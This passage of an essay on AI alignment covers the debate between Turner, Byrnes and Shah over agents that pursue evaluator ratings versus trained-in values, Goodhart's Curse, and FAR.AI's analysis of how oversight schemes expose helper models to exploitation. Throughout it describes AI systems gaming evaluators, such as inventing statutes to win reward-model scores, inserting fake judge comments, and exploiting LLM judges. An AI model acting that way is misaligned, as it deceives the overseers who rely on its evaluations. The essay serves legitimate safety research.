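Byrnes's other objection was that the conflict returns when developers train values into the agent. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to value diamonds. The AI learns a concept of a diamond that differs slightly from the programmer's, and it finds a very efficient way to make things that fit its own concept but not the programmer's. The programmer would say the AI had exploited an error, while the AI would think it had found a clever way to make diamonds. The conflict between the AI and an evaluator disappears only because the description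 leaves out the programmer.

After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed their disagreement to unclear writing. In December 2022 he added a clarification that he objects to using an evaluator only when its output is the main or sole thing the agent optimises. This addresses the complaint that any planner has to rate its plans somehow, but the programmer's concept and the AI's may still not match.

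The alignment researcher Rohin Shah made this mismatch his main objection. He argued that nearly every promising proposal uses information from people to select an AI's plans, and risks selecting for something slightly different from what people want. An agent that pursues a rating may trick the evaluator, while one whose developers try to give it values directly may acquire the wrong ones. The hard-working boy might instead have learned to value difficult tasks, and so enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades got worse. Similarly, training might reward an AI for showing its evaluator a picture of diamonds, or for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and the AI might later fill the universe with quartz.

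Shah concluded that the size of the discrepancy matters, and that Turner had described the danger of one design without comparing it with the danger of the other. Counting the ways each design might fail doesn't show which is more dangerous, because one large error could do more harm than two small ones.

Turner answered that values can be imperfect without leading to disaster. Someone obsessed with pink diamonds and someone obsessed with white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but he doesn't expect an AI that pursues diamond ratings to make any. He thinks of values as many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. If one were weaker, the agent would plan a little differently in those situations and still make diamonds. But a single greatly overrated plan is enough to ruin an agent that searches for the highest rating.

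Shah replied that the difficulty is an agent acquiring a wrong value and pursuing it with all its ability, not an agent missing a fragment of the right value. He also argued that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. Turner's examples don't settle the disagreement, because they include both a harmless difference in values (the pink and white diamonds) and a harmful one (the quartz).

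A defender of Turner's position in the same discussion made the case for trained-in values more precisely. If the agent is meant to pursue ratings, developers must build an agent that really pursues them and an evaluator that withstands every plan the agent can devise. If it is meant to pursue diamonds, they only have to build an agent that really pursues diamonds. Shah replied that developers can't do this without rating the agent's behaviour accurately in training, and that an evaluator good enough for that would be most of the way to being secure. He allowed that the standards might differ, and that an 80% solution might be enough for training where an agent that pursued ratings would need 99%.

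The main issue seems to be how accurate the evaluator has to be. In training, it has to correctly rate what the agent actually does. If high ratings become the agent's goal, the evaluator has to correctly rate every plan the agent might ever find, including plans it finds after becoming much more capable. An exploit too rare to come up in training does no harm there, but an agent searching for high ratings could look for it deliberately.

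This favours Turner, but the lower standard is still hard to meet. In Wang's experiments, policies came to exploit most of their judges within 150 training steps. Slightly wrong values might also produce good behaviour throughout training, and developers would then discover the error only when the agent had more options. Shah adds that an agent with its own values isn't automatically safe as it becomes more capable either, just as many people would harm themselves if they could edit their own brains. A good evaluator might reject plans that made the agent much more intelligent without also improving the evaluator, and it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

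Shah and Turner disagree less about practice than about theory. Shah expects most AI systems in the near and medium term to pursue goals directly, even if developers use methods such as debate to train them. He thinks these methods are useful for giving a system the right goals. Turner thinks researchers who accept his argument should spend less time trying to secure evaluators and more on how training shapes what an agent values.

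### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in *Goodhart's Curse*, that an agent that maximises a proxy score U will tend to choose outcomes where U is higher than the true objective V, even if it isn't hostile or deliberately looking for errors. The title combines the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law.

Building an agent that treats U as an uncertain estimate and keeps improving it would only partly avoid this. Yudkowsky argues that such an agent needs a definition of what it is estimating, which he calls T. As the agent learns, U gets closer to T and the errors that came from ignorance disappear, but the agent will still exploit any difference between T and V.

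Suppose developers define human values by reference to the human brain. While the agent knows little about brains, it treats people's warnings as evidence and is cautious about anything that might be bad. Later it scans a brain and concludes that, under the definition, the best outcome is to feed people heroin. People shout at it to stop, but it learns nothing new from this about what the definition favours. The agent was cautious only because it was unsure what the definition favoured, so it stopped being cautious once it learned more, even though the definition had been wrong from the start.

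This example is a problem for both sides of the later debate. As Byrnes and Shah argue, an agent that uses evaluations to pursue some other goal is safer only if that goal is right. But a clever evaluator based on what people would approve of also relies on a definition of what is good, and that definition can be wrong in the same way.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies, though Kwa and colleagues have since worked out some of them. He also points out that the curse doesn't work equally in both directions. An AI that maximised smiles might produce vast numbers of microscopic smiling faces and no happiness, while one that maximised human happiness would still produce more smiles than usual.

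### Selection without pursuit

Turner's argument is about what a finished agent pursues. He has no objection to developers using an evaluator to supply rewards during training that teach an agent to care about diamonds. Training strengthens whatever tendencies led to reward, so the resulting agent may care about diamonds, about ratings or about something else that happened to go along with them.

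An agent can produce exploits without pursuing the evaluator's score. In best-of-n sampling, the base policy writes its answers without reference to the evaluator, and exploits reach the user because the evaluator selects them. In reinforcement learning, if the reward model overrates citations, a policy trained to explain contracts may learn a habit of inventing statutes, even if nothing in its network represents the reward model or its scores.

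In principle, developers could tell these cases apart by changing the evaluator without training the policy further. If the new reward model penalised invented statutes and the policy received a full description of it, a policy that invented statutes out of habit would continue, while an agent that pursued the score would stop and start looking for errors in the new model. Similarly, if the coin in the game CoinRun is always at the right-hand end during training, an agent that pursues coins behaves identically to one that runs to the right, and an observer has to move the coin to tell them apart.

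Most of the experiments with reward models and LLM judges don't include a test of this kind, so they provide evidence about selection but little about what the policies pursued. Some of the behaviour does look aimed at the evaluator. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, for example, the solver inserted comments written as if by the judge. But training would have reinforced such comments whatever first produced them.

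Turner's remedy can't prevent exploits in training, because developers who want an agent to care about diamonds still have to decide what to reward. In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that robust evaluation is "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", and that it is easy to describe plausible ways of training an agent without it. Such a description is weaker evidence than a trained agent that kept its intended values as it became more capable would be.

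### Oversight schemes that expose a helper model

Developers can also ask which uses of an evaluator expose it to exploitation, without settling what the agent pursues. Researchers at the safety nonprofit FAR.AI did this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They distinguish a main system, which acts in the world, from the helper models that developers use to train or check it. They expect helpers to have exploitable errors, so the danger depends on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit them. The ratings in the table are the researchers' own judgements.

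| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

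There is a strong incentive to fool the helper whenever its output is the training signal. This applies to debate as well as to an ordinary reward model, because training still maximises debate's more careful verdicts. Even if the main system isn't trying to fool its helper, training will favour changes to its weights that happen to do so.

Imitation creates much less pressure because training only rewards matching the demonstrations, but it also limits the system to roughly human performance. Iterated amplification tries to exceed that limit by having a model trained by imitation pass parts of harder questions to copies of itself, then training a new model to imitate the combined answers. The model has a lot of information about its copies' weaknesses, which explains the high rating for ability, but it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail. One bad answer could still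 spread through the rest of the calculation.

Repeated use of an auditing tool also optimises against it, though less obviously. If developers adjust the training and test again until the system passes, they are selecting for systems that pass, including any that pass because of an error in the test. Developers have a reason to retest, since they are unlikely to abandon an expensive system because it failed once. A test used only once, after training, gives the system no opportunity to learn from the result.

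The FAR.AI researchers recommend keeping helpers separate from the main system wherever possible, and never training on the results of a test that developers need as a check. They also suggest using several very different checks, so that one may still give a warning if the others fail. When a helper has to supply the training signal, developers could periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest evaluator. The evaluator then only has to avoid being fooled twice by the same exploit, and a large difference between the old and new runs may reveal an unnoticed exploit. The Go experiments suggest this approach has a limit, since defenders that had learned to stop known attacks still lost to slight variations on them.

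In 2023 they gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of a later solution and a 35% chance of none. A solution only had to ensure that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A helper can meet that standard while being far from perfect. Their example is a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for arriving, subtracts 10 for a crash and mistakenly gives 3 for circling the block when certain stickers are on the road signs. Optimising that score would produce an annoying car, but not a dangerous one. Turner's premises would all hold for this car, so his argument also requires the overrated plans to be seriously harmful, which depends on the task and on what the agent can do.
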